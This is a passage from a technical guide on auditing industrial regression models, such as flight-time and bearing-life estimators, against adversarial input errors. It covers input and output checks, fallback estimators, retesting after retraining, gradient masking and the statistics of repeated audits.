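| Physical check on the output | A worn part whose estimated life rises without a repair | An estimate that is too high by the same amount on every flight |
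| Simpler fallback estimator | Model errors that the simpler method does not share | Errors in inputs that both methods use |
| Narrower operating domain | Failures in the excluded conditions | Failures in the remaining conditions |

**Columns and sensors.** The auditor can find a fragile column by attacking one column at a time. Benfield and colleagues instead measure how far their adversary moved each column, and suggest that a column needing little change, such as a wine's chloride content, is especially vulnerable. But a small change may indicate the opposite, that the model is insensitive to that column. In the earlier example with a scaled gradient of (3, −4, 0), a Euclidean attack leaves the third input unchanged because the model ignores it.

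Removing a column can also help less than expected. Without the initial estimate, the flight-time model might rely more heavily on distance and speed. Adding a second sensor gives the model more information. If the model receives the average of two sensors, a 10-unit error in one becomes a 5-unit error. With three sensors, the system can use the middle reading and ignore one faulty sensor, however wrong it is. Copying one sensor's reading into two columns provides neither benefit because both columns contain the same error.

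**Checks on the inputs.** Range and consistency checks work best against mistyped values. They rarely catch errors within a sensor's stated limits, because the resulting rows look normal. Checks over many rows can catch some of these errors. Suppose planned and flown distances differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 km. The average difference over 400 flights then has a standard deviation of only 0.5 km, so a constant error of 3 km is easy to detect.

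Arce and colleagues also tested purification, which is meant to clean a row before it reaches the model. The errors with purification were competitive with those of their best retrained models, but one version gave badly misleading uncertainty estimates. That would matter if the system used those estimates to decide when to switch to a fallback.

**Checks on the output.** A bearing's remaining life should fall by about one flight with each flight flown, until someone repairs or replaces it. A rule that only forbids increases would miss an estimate that stays at 31 flights while the true figure falls from 30 to 10. A rule that requires a fall of at least 5 over any 10 flights would raise an alarm with 20 flights left, in time for a replacement that takes 10. Developers often train such models to give a constant estimate while a part is healthy, so this rule should apply only once the estimate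 has dropped below a set level.

The system should raise an alarm instead of silently correcting the estimate. If it capped each estimate at the previous one, one false low reading would lower every later estimate too.

**Fallback estimators.** A fallback can limit the model's error as well as replace the model when it fails. Suppose a simple rule adds 4 minutes to the initial estimate, and the system uses the model's estimate if it is within 5 minutes of the rule's estimate and the rule's estimate otherwise. For Paris–Rome, the rule gives 105 + 4 = 109 minutes, so the system only accepts estimates between 104 and 114. The flight takes 110 minutes, so the error stays between −6 and +4, within the tolerance, whatever the model predicts.

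This protection depends on the initial estimate being right. If the distance input is 60 km too high, the initial estimate rises by 4.5 minutes and the system accepts anything up to 118.5 minutes, which is an overestimate of 8.5 minutes. The auditor should therefore attack the model and the fallback together, using the same incorrect inputs.

If the company restricts the model to a narrower operating domain, the new audit should include rows outside that domain that an input error could place inside it. For example, if the model is restricted to flights of up to 2,000 km and recorded distances can be wrong by up to 10 km, a flight of 2,005 km may appear as 1,995 km. The audit should therefore include flights of up to 2,010 km.

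A system can also reject rows unlike its training data. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) uses spectral normalisation to keep such rows recognisable inside the network. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and the normalisation limits how steep that correction can be. With a limit of 0.5 and three layers, the distance between two rows stays between 0.5³ = 0.125 and 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times its original value, so very unusual rows remain far from familiar ones. A small adversarial change leaves a row close to the original, so this check is unlikely to detect it.

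### Repeating the audit

The auditor has to run a new attack on the changed model. Suppose the original model has a scaled gradient of (3, −4, 0), and an attack with p = 2 and δ = 0.1 shifts its output by 0.5. After retraining, the gradient is (3, 1, −4). A new attack shifts the output by 0.51, so the worst case has not improved. The old perturbation, (0.06, −0.08, 0), shifts it by only 0.1, so reusing that perturbation would make the model look 80% better.

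Benfield and colleagues calculated their test attacks from one initial set of weights. Their results therefore show how well the retrained models resist attacks on an earlier model, but not how well they would resist attacks calculated from their own weights.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) contains another warning sign. A logistic regression model trained on ordinary rows scored 0.904 on ordinary test rows, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After adversarial training, the same type of model scored about 0.947 on attacked rows, even though an attack should make the task harder. The cause may be label leaking, in which the attack uses the true answer to choose its direction and a model trained on attacked rows learns to infer the answer from the perturbation. This could also happen in regression, where the sign of the perturbation may indicate whether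 the original model's estimate was too high or too low.

In the same study, training on one-step attacks protected models about equally well against multi-step attacks, and vice versa. Both kinds of attack follow the gradient, so the new audit still needs a search that doesn't use the retrained model's gradient, such as one that applies perturbations calculated on the original model.

This matters most if a repair has hidden the gradient. Ibn Khedher and colleagues list gradient masking, which conceals gradient information from attackers, among the defences available to industry. For example, a flight-time model might round its estimate to the nearest 5 minutes. Its gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack finds nothing, but the model is as sensitive as before and rounding can add up to 2.5 minutes to its error. An auditor with full access can attack the unrounded estimate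 and then measure the error after rounding.

**The search should include the new checks as constraints**, like those already in the specification. Otherwise the attack might choose a distance of 1,040 km, which the planning system rejects, and never try 1,089 km, which it accepts. A rejected row still needs an estimate, so it should count as a failure if the fallback's estimate is off by more than the tolerance. The auditor should also count how many ordinary rows the checks reject, because staff may switch off a check that raises too many false alarms.

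A retest should use new rows, because once developers have studied the failures in the first 20,000 flights, they can tune the model to those flights. The Thales test set is large enough for 36 separate audits of this size.

Even when each version is tested on new rows, a model that should fail can pass by chance, and repeated attempts make this more likely. Suppose a model's true exceedance rate is 0.12%, above the 0.1% limit. The auditor would expect 24 failures in 20,000 flights, but the model has about a one in four chance of producing 20 or fewer and passing. If the developers submit five versions with this same rate and the auditor tests each on new flights, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. The audit report should list every attempt, and the specification should set a stricter limit for repeated attempts.

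**Clean and attacked errors should be reported together.** The specification should otherwise stay the same so that the results are comparable. The table shows an invented example for three versions of the flight-time system, tested on the same 20,000 new flights. For every flight that the attacks do not break, a proof shows that no attack within the specification can break it.

| Result | Original model | Retrained model | Retrained model with checks and fallback |
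|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean error | 1.9 min | 2.1 min | 2.1 min |
| Ordinary flights sent to the fallback | None | None | 60 |
| Failures on clean inputs | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Failures under attack | 58 | 24 | 17 |

Retraining cuts the failures under attack by more than half, to 24, which is still above the limit of 20. Adding the checks and fallback lowers the number to 17, so the system passes if the limit applies to the observed rate. The repairs also triple the failures on clean inputs, so a company that seldom sees input errors near the limits may prefer the original model.
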